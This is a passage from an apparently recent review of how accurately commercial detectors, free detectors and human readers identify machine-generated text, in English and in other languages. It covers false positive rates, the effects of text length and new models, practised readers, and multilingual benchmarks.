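Almost all this evidence comes from old texts, because nobody can be sure who wrote the new ones. Karr and colleagues also tested abstracts from 2023 to 2025, of which Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Pangram flagged 27% of abstracts in theology and 2% in chemistry, and they warn institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. The style of theological writing is unlikely to be the main cause, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Greater use of AI in theology is a simpler explanation, though the data cannot confirm it.

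Desai and colleagues also found that some general-purpose language models can now serve as detectors. They gave each model a document and a written request to judge its origin, with no examples or web access. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of the fully machine-generated ones, the same share as Pangram. This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who had written the wording 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The choice of model still matters a lot, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a current model, mislabelled about 14% of the human texts in that sample.

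### The effect of length

In Jabarian and Imas's results, detectors are generally more accurate on longer texts, which give them more evidence. The table shows each detector's worst results at each length, using the tailored thresholds. The first figure is the highest FPR in any genre, and the second is the highest share of machine texts missed for any combination of genre and language model.

| Type of text | Average length of human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
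|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés | 790–970 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| News and blogs | 200–460 words | 0.1% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 4.5% | 0.3% / 2.1% |
| Product and restaurant reviews | 80–130 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.4% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Passages from four genres | under 50 words | 2.5% / 22% | 3.3% / 44% | incomplete |

Originality.ai did not score some of the shortest passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison. Both high miss rates in the bottom row come from news passages by Claude Opus 4. All the miss rates for short news items are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests there were only nine passages per model. Pangram's 22% would then be two misses and GPTZero's 44% would be four. In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% of the short passages and GPTZero at most 20%.

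Some of the short machine texts may also have been unusually easy to detect. In one example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to make jokes about people with dwarfism. Any regular user would recognise that reply as a chatbot's, so detecting it is little evidence that a detector can identify a machine-written restaurant review of the same length.

The long texts in this test are novels and résumés and the short ones are reviews, so genre changes along with length. A cleaner experiment would shorten the same texts, as Ozaman did in Kazakh. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) found that free detectors' errors varied widely on short English texts and usually fell as texts got longer, though a few detectors got worse again beyond about 400 words.

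### Why free detectors often fail on new material

Researchers knew early on that a detector could be nearly perfect on one kind of text and useless on another. In *M4* (2023), a RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia articles was 99.6% accurate on other Wikipedia articles but only 47.8% accurate on how-to guides from WikiHow, where it caught 1.2% of the machine texts. A classifier trained on scientific abstracts caught 96.8% of the machine texts among the same guides but also flagged most of the human ones, so its accuracy was only 55.3%.

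In 2024, Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a larger test collection of 11 million human and machine texts, including some altered to make detection harder. Stowe and Patil drew samples from RAID and three other collections to make seven English test sets, then ran 15 versions of six free detectors on them. Every version had an AUROC of 0.60 or less on at least one set, although all but one reached at least 0.82 on their best set. One version of a detector called BiScope had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 on the RAID texts but only 0.57 on another set.

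Stowe and Patil's ranking of the detectors also depended on the metric and the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, Binoculars had an average rank of 2.6 out of 15 for precision, the share of flags that are right, and 11.0 for true positive rate (TPR). When they instead set each detector's threshold so that its FPR equalled its miss rate on a sample, Binoculars fell to 11.7 for precision and rose to first place for TPR on every set. On test sets made up mostly of machine texts, a program that labelled everything machine-generated beat many detectors on F1, a popular measure that combines precision and TPR.

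Stowe and Patil also tested detectors on human writing from outside the usual collections: amateur stories, essays by pupils aged 11 to 17, and short Twitter posts. RADAR wrongly flagged 82% of the stories, 32% of the essays and practically all the Twitter posts as machine-generated. Binoculars flagged 10% of the stories, almost none of the essays and 3% of the Twitter posts, but it caught only half the machine texts in the main tests. None of the detectors correctly labelled more than 80% of both the human and the machine texts. Stowe and Patil also trained a RoBERTa classifier on 10,000 texts from RAID, and it flagged 96% of the pupils' essays, so drawing training data from a large and varied collection does not guarantee that a detector will work on schoolwork. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues similarly found that classifiers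 were highly sensitive to differences in style and text complexity.

Stowe and Patil excluded commercial detectors, so their results don't contradict the good results for Pangram and GPTZero. In studies that tested both kinds, commercial detectors usually did better than free ones, but not always. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* scored seven detectors by their accuracy at fixed thresholds. Pangram came first with 0.982 and GPTZero second with 0.909, but the free detector ImBD tied with the commercial Originality.ai at 0.897. Free detectors also differ in which texts they misclassify. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, report that a free model from Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university websites but more on .com sites.

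The best commercial detectors probably do better because their makers keep retraining them, as Pangram does with its detector's own false positives. Many free detectors never change after release. The RoBERTa classifier that did badly in Jabarian and Imas's study was trained on text from a model released in 2019.

### When a new language model appears

Retraining matters because language models keep changing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite abstracts from PNAS, and they gave 400 rewrites by each model to Pangram 3.3.2. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model tested. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human, so a verdict of "AI-assisted" counted as a detection. The same version had flagged one human abstract in 5,000, so an editor could have trusted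 nearly every flag but would have learned very little when it didn't flag an abstract.

A model's age didn't predict how often Pangram missed its text. To find out what did, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors, calibrated to a false positive rate of 1%. For 18 of the 20 newer models, detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and these two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. A detector can therefore keep working through several releases and then fail on the next.

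Adding the new model to the training data solved only part of the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each language model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts, because each detector added its own false flags. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models had a false positive rate near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

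Pangram missed four-fifths of one model's texts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, but Desai and colleagues found that it caught 97%. Desai and colleagues tested a later version, since Pangram had retired 3.3.2 at the end of September, and their figure is for texts in which a model supplied both the ideas and the wording. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the content of every abstract came from a scientist. How much the model contributes can matter a lot, even when the model is the same. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram missed 2.6% of the abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the full text of an older article, but 36% of those it produced by reworking the existing abstract. GPTZero missed 16% and 62%.

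### Whose writing these tests leave out

Most of the human texts in these tests are the kind found in public archives. Epoch AI deliberately chose well-known writers. The novels and news articles that Jabarian and Imas tested had been edited, as had the PNAS abstracts. Jabarian and Imas also tested blogs and reviews, which are more casual, but nobody wrote them under exam conditions or for a teacher. Stowe and Patil tested schoolwork only with free detectors. Desai and colleagues included student essays, but their headline FPR combines them with news, fiction and academic writing.

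The most serious omission is data on second-language writers. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reports results by the writer's first language, so the FPR for this group could be much higher than their low overall FPRs. Some of the PNAS authors presumably write English as a second language, but a published abstract has usually had help from co-authors, reviewers and editors that a student's essay has not. The admissions essay study is a partial exception. It found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for people who had to take an English test, although these were graduates applying to a competitive master's programme.

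## How well people can tell, in English and in their own languages

Most people judging a single text do only slightly better than guessing, even in their first language. People who often write with language models, and so know how the output usually reads, can do much better. In one English experiment, the combined vote of five such people was about as accurate as the best commercial detector. Some other high scores come from tests that were easier than the task a teacher or editor faces.

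### Early experiments

The belief that people can't recognise machine-generated text at all comes largely from experiments with models that are now obsolete. In 2021, Clark and colleagues showed people English stories, news articles and recipes. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives their accuracy as 58% for texts by GPT-2 and 50% for texts by its successor, GPT-3. Clark and colleagues also trained readers with written advice, annotated examples or labelled pairs of texts. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) gives accuracy after training as 55%. Only the annotated examples had a significant effect, according to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025).

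Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could identify machine-generated self-descriptions in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that accuracy was between 50% and 52% across six experiments with 4,600 people. Readers relied on features of the wording rather than guessing at random, but only some of those features indicated a machine. Someone who relies on a useless cue can answer consistently and confidently without being right more often than chance.

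### Ordinary readers since ChatGPT

In most recent tests, ordinary readers scored at chance or slightly above it. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected verdicts from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them machine-generated. About 59% of the verdicts were right, and readers leaned slightly towards answering "human". Structured and factual texts were easier to judge than more complex genres. Readers improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% as they went along. Two detectors reached 88% on the same texts. The abstract does not name the language of the texts, so the 59% can't be taken as a figure for English.

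*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Only two of its 24 results on text were clearly above chance. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a person or an AI wrote a narrative 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women in online conversations were right 85% of the time when researchers had warned them that their partner might be an AI, and 52% of the time when they had not.

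However, the review's test for "above chance" was too strict because it used the number of readers as the sample size, as though each had judged only one text. In one study, two raters identified 97% and 99% of AI-written personal statements, but with a sample size of two, the margin of error runs from about a third to 100%. A better summary is the review's average for application statements, essays and manuscripts, which was 58% when weighted by sample size.

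*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had the largest recent group of readers. It asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine text. This evidence is weaker than the number of readers suggests. The newest of the six models was GPT-4o, from 2024, and about 98% of the fragments were machine-generated, so the study is a poor measure of how often readers mistake human writing for machine text.

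In a Japanese-language survey, Zaitsu and colleagues showed 403 adults eight short comments on government policy, one by a person and one by each of seven language models. Across the seven machine texts, 44% of the answers were "machine" and 43% were "human", with the rest undecided. The person's comment got almost the same response, 48% "machine" and 45% "human". OpenAI's o1 wrote the most convincing comment, which 59% of readers judged to be human.

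The article also states that only 31.5% of participants recognised the human text, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on Russian, repeats that figure. But by the survey's own counts, 182 of 403 people, or 45%, called the text human. The lower figure matches the share who judged a Claude 3.5 comment to be human, so someone probably copied the wrong line. Neither figure gives an FPR for Japanese writing in general, because the survey included only one human text. The human and machine comments did differ measurably, though, since a classifier that counted function words and grammatical patterns was 99.8% accurate on the 450 comments from which the eight came.

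### Practised readers of English

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) compared readers who write with language models and readers who don't. They hired freelancers to read English nonfiction articles one at a time, in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines. A model had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles, at a similar length. For each article, the readers judged whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in writing. Nobody told them which answers were right.

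Readers' confidence is little evidence that they can identify machine-generated text. Four of the readers either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. When GPT-4o wrote the machine articles, these four caught 57% of them and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance, yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. Five practised readers caught 93% of the same machine articles and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4.4.

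The practised readers went on to judge four more batches, 300 articles in all. The table gives each reader's TPR, followed by the FPR.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | All five batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% / 3% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 7% | 97% / 7% |
| 2 | 97% / 0% | 80% / 30% | 90% / 10% | 88% / 12% |
| 3 | 87% / 7% | 100% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 59% / 2% |
| 4 | 90% / 7% | 97% / 13% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 6% |
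| 5 | 93% / 0% | 93% / 7% | 93% / 0% | 93% / 1% |
| Majority of the five | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 99% / 0% |

The majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-pro. A vote helps because different readers make different mistakes. If each of five readers missed 7% of machine texts and their mistakes were unrelated, at least three would miss the same text only about 0.3% of the time. In practice, their mistakes are partly related because readers share some habits. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

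Individual readers were much less dependable than the panel. Reader 2, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. That reader relied heavily on a mental list of words typical of AI, which would have come from other models. Reader 3 was excellent on earlier batches but caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, OpenAI's newest model at the time. O1-pro used contractions and slang, which reader 3 took as signs of a human writer. The five readers' average TPR fell to 74% on the harder of the two batches containing machine articles that the researchers had altered to avoid detection.

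On the same 300 articles, Pangram detected 98% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, while GPTZero detected 85% and wrongly flagged 1%. So a panel could match the best software of early 2025 and also explain its verdicts, at $2 per reading or $10 per article. A single practised reader was usually less accurate than Pangram, and an accused student's work would usually be judged by only one reader.

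These results come from very few people. One reader stood out in a first group of five, and Russell and colleagues then hired four more with a similar background. Their good results on later batches are unlikely to be luck, but nine readers are too few to show how common the skill is among people who write with AI. All nine were native English speakers, and the human articles were professionally edited American journalism, so the FPRs in the table may not apply to a student's essay, especially one by a second-language writer.

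### Native speakers in nine languages

The highest average accuracy for other languages comes from *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested entropy scores. Its 19 annotators were native speakers of the languages they judged, and all studied or worked with language models. They averaged 87.6% accuracy over 8,778 items in nine languages. Results for individual sets of texts ranged from about 50% to 100%, as this selection shows.

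| Texts | Task | Annotators | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries of peer reviews | pairs | 1 | 400 | 99.8% |
| Chinese answers from the website Zhihu | pairs | 5 | 428 | 99.6% |
| Arabic news from *Youm7* | pairs | 1 | 1,000 | 92.7% |
| Japanese news | pairs | 2 | 300 | 86.4% |
| Hindi news | pairs | 1 | 600 | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese news | pairs | 1 | 600 | 80.3% |
| Russian academic summaries | single texts | 1 | 300 | 80.0% |
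| Kazakh Wikipedia | pairs | 2 | 300 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | pairs | 1 | 600 | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | single texts | 1 | 900 | 50.1% |

Accuracy varied with the type of text and the model that wrote it, so the table should not be read as a ranking of languages. In Arabic, accuracy ran from 50.1% on tweets to 100% on one set of news articles, a range as wide as that of the whole study. In Vietnamese, it was about 30 points higher on news than on Wikipedia. English appears only once, in a narrow academic genre with one annotator. Wang and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia is hard because models have memorised so much of it, and that tweets are hard because they are short. One annotator judged Italian news by three models and was right 100% of the time about GPT-4o's articles but 88% of the time about those by Anita, a much smaller model adapted to Italian.

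The 87.6% average is also unstable, falling to about 85% when every item has equal weight. Sixteen of the study's 21 sets had only one annotator each, so a low score may reflect a tired or unlucky annotator as easily as a difficult genre. When several people judged the same texts, they mostly agreed. All five readers of the Chinese answers scored 99% or 100%, but they were all specialists in language models.

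Several features of the study made the task easier than it would be for an editor. In 10 of the 21 sets, annotators had seen labelled examples before they started. Machine texts often had bullet points and other formatting, while the human texts were solid blocks, possibly because they lost their original layout during collection. In a second round on 13 of the sets, Wang and colleagues tried to make the machine texts more like human ones, and average accuracy dropped to 72.5%.

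Most importantly, for 6,478 of the 8,778 items, annotators saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to say which was which. They judged one text at a time in only two sets, which had 1,200 items between them, and their accuracy on those was about 58%. Most of the 1,200 were the Arabic tweets, so the low score may be due to the tweets rather than the single-text format. The tweet result is also worse than it looks, because two-thirds of the tweets were machine-generated and someone who always answered "machine" would have scored 67%.

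### Why pairs are easier than single texts

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model judgments under uncertainty, shows how much a pair can help. Suppose each text strikes a reader as machine-like to some degree, *x*. For human texts, *x* varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For machine texts, it varies by the same amount around an average of *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). A skilled reader has a large *d′*, and a reader who is guessing has a *d′* of 0.

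With a single text, the reader must decide how machine-like is too machine-like. If human and machine texts are equally common and the reader doesn't favour either answer, the best cut-off is halfway between the two averages, which gives

accuracy on single texts = Φ(*d′*/2).

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point *z* standard deviations above its average. With a pair, the reader needs no cut-off and can simply choose the text with the larger *x*. The difference between the two impressions has an average of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2, so

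accuracy on pairs = Φ(*d′*/√2).

Dividing *d′* by √2 instead of 2 gives a larger number, so the same reader scores higher on pairs than on single texts. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs requires a *d′* of about 1.63. A reader with that *d′* would be right about single texts Φ(0.82), or about 79%, of the time.

The 79% figure is only illustrative, because it treats the 19 annotators as one reader and all 8,778 items as pairs, and assumes that the reader's impressions of the two texts are independent. When both texts are on the same subject, a reader can compare them point by point, so the advantage of pairs may be larger. Pairs are clearly easier, though. Milička and colleagues cite an experiment that used both formats, in which people did better on pairs.

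The same formulas can be used to compare other results. Russell's practised readers judged single articles and were about 95% accurate in the first batch, which corresponds to about 99% on pairs, level with the Chinese annotators. The 59% in *TURING* corresponds to about 63% on pairs.

An unbiased reader's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs equals the reader's AUROC, so it can't be used to choose a threshold. Under the same assumptions, a reader with a *d′* of 1.63 who flags so few texts that the FPR is only 1% would catch about 24% of machine texts. A teacher who can usually pick the machine essay out of a pair may still have to miss most machine essays to avoid accusing honest students.

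### The cues readers use

Russell and colleagues sorted their practised readers' explanations by the kind of evidence they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53% of them and sentence structure in 36%. Grammar and punctuation, originality, and the style of quotations each came up in 22% to 25%. Readers noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while models use synonyms such as "notes" and "explains". They also noticed that every expert in a machine-generated article seemed to talk the same way. One reader paid attention to names, which were a useful clue because 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones included an Emily or a Sarah.

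The less experienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any rare or fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas practised readers knew which words models overuse. They also attributed neutral prose to machines, so they wrongly flagged many news articles. They expected people to write more grammatically than models, but the models were more grammatical. Vocabulary misled practised readers too, typically when a journalist had used "crucial" or "delve".

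In an experiment by Milička and colleagues, Czech readers tended to assume that the more readable text in a pair was the human one, but they found the machine text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. They also expected machines to write formal, static prose, like an administrative document. This helped them when the machine text was formal and misled them when it was lively.

Wang and colleagues list five differences that their annotators noticed across languages. Some can help in any language, but others require knowledge of the local language or culture. The table combines them with cues from the other studies.

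| Cue for machine authorship | Where readers reported it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite words such as "testament" and "crucial" | English | The words differ between models and languages, and people use them too |
| Formulaic structure | English articles, Chinese school essays | Schools teach some of the same formulas |
| Few specific names, dates or figures | Most of the nine languages | A person may also write in generalities |
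| Bullet points and other formatting | Most of the nine languages | Copying a text can remove or add them |
| Little regional, cultural or religious detail | Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh, Chinese | The reader needs to know the culture, and some topics call for no such detail |
| Stray English words | Languages other than English | Many bilingual people mix languages |
| Wording that reads like a translation | Kazakh | Some human texts read this way too |

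The cue about translation comes from Ozaman, who also reviewed 48 of the machine-generated Kazakh passages. Nine of them read like machine translation, including 5 of the 15 by Google's Gemma 4 31B, because they had phrases copied word for word from Russian or incoherent sentences. But 5 of the 52 human passages gave the same impression. As a test for machine authorship, this cue would have a TPR of 19% and an FPR of 10%. These figures may overstate how well it works, because the reviewer knew which passages were supposed to be human.

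A grammatical cue that works in one language may not work in another. In English, flawless grammar is weak evidence of a machine, because current models rarely make mistakes. Czech readers who believed that AI writes grammatically also did better, at least among those who received no feedback. In a low-resource language, where models have had less text to learn from, clumsy grammar might point to a machine instead. A reader who applied that rule to a second-language writer would wrongly conclude that a machine wrote the text. The same error could therefore count for or against a writer, depending on the language and the reader's assumptions.

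The reasons readers give may not fully explain their decisions. Participants in *TURING* could justify a verdict by choosing from a set of descriptors, and they tended to associate monotony and poor cohesion with AI. These descriptors had very little effect on accuracy. After statistical correction, the measured linguistic features of the texts had no robust effect on the verdicts.

### Language skill, experience and feedback

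Knowing a language well is not enough to recognise machine text in it. The Japanese survey shows this for ordinary adults. Applied linguists also could not reliably identify machine-generated research abstracts in a 2023 study cited by *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025). Moreno, Névéol and colleagues found in *Limitations of Human Identification of Automatically Generated Text* (2024) that, in both French and English, ChatGPT's texts had features in common but readers could not clearly identify them.

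Teaching experience also seems to help only a little. Milička and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which new and experienced teachers tried to tell machine-generated essays from those by second-language writers. Both groups were overconfident. The new teachers could not tell the difference, and the experienced ones did slightly better on good essays but not on weak ones. One explanation is that the experienced teachers didn't expect a model to write badly, though it will when asked.

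Familiarity with language models has a larger effect, in Chinese as well as English. In a 2023 study by Guo and colleagues, summarised by Wang and colleagues, frequent users of language models averaged above 90%, while other readers scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. The study included only eight frequent users and nine other readers, and its texts came from GPT-3.5, but the results are consistent with Russell's and with the high scores of Wang's specialists.

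The Czech experiment appears to contradict this. Milička and colleagues gave 254 native speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, in which GPT-4o and a human author had continued the same text. Participants who used language models more frequently did no better than the others. This may be partly because the researchers asked how often people used a model, but not whether they wrote with it. Someone who gets recipes and travel tips from a chatbot every day may never look closely at its prose. Some of Russell's unsuccessful readers also used models, but not for writing. The Czech passages were also much shorter than Russell's articles, so even a practised reader would have had fewer clues.

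Feedback helped the Czech participants. The half who learned after every pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for the others. By the formulas for pairs, these scores correspond to about 61% and 54% on single texts. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, more than doubling over the 17 pairs. Without it, accuracy did not improve. People's most confident answers were their most accurate with feedback but their least accurate without it, when fewer than 50% were correct.

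This suggests that a teacher or editor could improve in an afternoon, given the right labelled examples and an immediate answer after each one. The experiment tested people in a single session, so it is less clear how long the improvement lasts. Loth and colleagues also saw ratings improve over the first 15 to 20 texts but decline after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. Few of their participants judged that many texts, but the decline is a reason to avoid having a tired reader judge the last essays in a large pile.

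The evidence for human judgment is therefore strongest for panels of practised readers who are fluent in the language and have several hundred words to examine. So far, that evidence comes mostly from English and Chinese. None of the nine languages in Wang's study is from sub-Saharan Africa, and only one or two people judged the Kazakh, Hindi and Vietnamese texts.

Russell, Wang, Milička, Zaitsu and their colleagues all used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how well people recognise text by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Fable 5.2. Software has since improved. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook based on their readers' own cues, it caught 78% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. The best general-purpose models in the tests by Desai and colleagues needed no guidebook, and they can also explain their verdicts, which used to be an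 advantage of human readers. People may have kept up, since far more of them now write with AI. But reader 3 caught every Claude article and later missed most of o1-pro's, so even a reader who has done well needs to be retested on labelled text from each new model.

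## How detectors perform outside English

A detector built for English can be useless in another language. One public detector flagged four-fifths of human-written Kazakh passages as machine-generated. Detectors trained on texts in the target language do far better and are nearly perfect on several benchmarks. But some of that success comes from how researchers build the tests, and it often doesn't extend to unfamiliar genres, AI-edited text, or text from models developed for the local language.

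### Why a detector may not carry over

A zero-shot detector needs a language model trained on enough text in the target language. If the model was trained on little Kazakh, it assigns low probability to all Kazakh text, and the difference between human and machine text shrinks or disappears. Ozaman tested Binoculars on the same Kazakh passages with several pairs of scoring models. The AUROC was 0.93 with Google's small Gemma 4 E2B models and 0.51, about chance, with Qwen3-4B. Gemma may have had an advantage, because related Gemini models generated many of the machine texts. A cleaner comparison tested Fast-DetectGPT with mGPT, a multilingual model, and with a version of mGPT trained further on Kazakh. The extra training raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85.

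The model's vocabulary also suits some languages better than others. Common English words are usually single tokens, but a word in a language with little training text may split into several. The later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the average probability partly reflects spelling instead of the writer's choice of words. Many detectors also process only the first 512 tokens, which cover fewer words when each word takes more tokens. The effect on accuracy is hard to isolate because languages whose words split into many tokens usually have little training data as well. The two versions of mGPT share a vocabulary, so the improvement between them came from more training on Kazakh.

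Most trained detectors learned from English examples, and a cue such as the word "delve" doesn't help them identify machine-generated Kazakh. Even a detector trained in the right language can fail when the script changes. Kazakhstan is officially moving Kazakh from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet. Ozaman converted human and machine passages to the new alphabet, and the AUROC of a detector trained on Cyrillic Kazakh fell from 0.998 to 0.384, so human passages usually scored as more machine-like than machine ones. Converting the text back to Cyrillic before scoring it almost completely solved the problem. However, software had done the original conversion, and people's own Latin spellings may be harder to convert back.

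Finally, the examples labelled "human" may not have been written by people. Ozaman cites a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that machine translation accounts for much of the web text in low-resource languages. Collecting only pages from before ChatGPT doesn't exclude machine-translated text, because translation software is much older.

Translating texts into English so that a good English detector could check them made detection worse in two studies on Czech and Slovak, according to the review in *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025).

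### What the multilingual benchmarks found

*MULTITuDE* (2023), an early benchmark, has about 8,000 human and 66,000 machine-generated news articles in 11 languages. Only English, Spanish and Russian have training texts, so it mainly tests how well detectors trained on those languages work in the other eight, which include Arabic, Chinese and Catalan. A detector that later served as the baseline in a competition was 84.7% accurate on this benchmark, which is lower than the 89% that would result from labelling every article machine-generated.

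In *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) turned from news to social media. They collected about 58,000 human posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and had seven language models rewrite them, for a total of 472,097 texts. The median length is only 9 words on Discord and 18 on Twitter. Trained detectors still reached an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98, while zero-shot detectors reached 0.72 to 0.75. Conditions were close to ideal for the trained detectors, because the test posts came from the same platforms as the training posts and mostly from the same models. On news articles by a model the trained detectors had not seen, the zero-shot detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars sometimes beat them.

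The zero-shot detector LLM-Deviation did better on Hungarian and Czech posts (AUROC 0.94 and 0.93) than on English ones (0.80). Its AUROC was below 0.75 only in Catalan, but it was just 0.75 when posts in all languages were pooled. Typical scores probably differ between languages, so a human post in one can score like a machine post in another. A threshold that works for Hungarian could then wrongly flag many human posts in Catalan, and anyone who uses a zero-shot detector in several languages should calibrate it separately for each.

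*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference. Teams had to classify 151,425 texts in 15 languages as human-written or machine-generated. Six of the languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Norwegian and Vietnamese) were not in the data the teams had received earlier. The winner was 79.6% accurate, compared with 83.1% for the winner of a parallel English competition. Only seven teams in the multilingual competition beat the organisers' baseline of about 75%.

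The organisers conclude that accuracy drops significantly in unseen languages, but their own results by language don't show this clearly. The winning system averaged 78% on the nine familiar languages and 74% on the six new ones, while the baseline averaged 74% on the familiar languages and 81% on the new ones. The organisers also name Russian, at 89.6%, as one of the winner's best languages, but in their table that score belongs to Indonesian and the Russian score is 67.1%. Most teams scored 52.9% on Italian, a familiar language, probably because they labelled nearly every Italian text the same way. Kazakh scores ranged from 47.5% to 94.2%, and the system that scored highest was only 12% accurate on German.

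Results like these are weak evidence about the languages themselves. Macko and Kopal point out that the competition used different genres and models for different languages, so a low score in Italian may be due to the particular Italian texts in the test. In CEAID they avoided this by taking equal numbers of news articles and social media posts in seven Central European languages: Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. The best detectors trained on languages from the region had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. Zero-shot detectors reached 0.69 to 0.79, and three ready-made detectors trained on other data reached only 0.56 to 0.67.

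Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DetectRL-X*, balanced a much larger collection in the same way. It has 3.46 million texts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, spread evenly over six genres and four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human texts date from before 2022. Four representative detectors had an average F1 of 80.5% on English, slightly worse than on the other languages as a group. Arabic was the easiest language and Russian the hardest, although Wu and colleagues rate both as highly complex.

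The table compares the three benchmarks that report results for both kinds of detector. Scores are comparable within each row, but DetectRL-X's scores can't be compared directly with those in the first two rows because it uses F1 and they use AUROC.

| Benchmark | Trained detectors, overall | Trained detectors, languages absent from training | Zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSocial (22 languages) | 0.95–0.98 | 0.78–0.98 | 0.72–0.75 |
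| CEAID (7 languages) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.69–0.79 |
| DetectRL-X (8 languages) | 0.93–1.00 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.39–0.83 |

These collections leave out most of the world's languages. *BLUFF* (2026), by Lucas and colleagues, covers false and machine-generated content in 58 low-resource languages. But its Kazakh material consists only of human-written fact-checks, according to Ozaman, so it can't be used to test detection of machine-generated Kazakh.

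### Where the gap with English closes

Training a detector on text in the target language closes most of the gap, and training on related languages often works nearly as well. None of the CEAID detectors was trained on Slovak or Slovenian examples from the benchmark, yet the best ones reached 0.96 or more in Slovak and 0.94 or more in Slovenian. A shared border or language family poorly predicted which training languages would help. Detectors trained only on Croatian averaged 0.86 on Slovenian, a closely related language, while those trained only on Polish averaged 0.95.

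Training detectors on several languages seems to help them in languages they weren't trained on. Macko and colleagues trained one set of detectors on English Telegram posts and another on the same number of posts split among English, Spanish and Russian. Training on the mixture raised the average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.86 on Chinese and from 0.81 to 0.89 on Arabic, and lowered it by only 0.01 on English. It would therefore be reasonable to try a detector trained on several languages in a new language, provided someone first tests it on local writing.

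There is some evidence that machine-generated text can be easier to detect in other languages than in English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2023 study by Gritsay and colleagues that looked for machine-generated fragments in scientific documents. The same approach reached an F1 of 0.97 in Russian and 0.83 in English.

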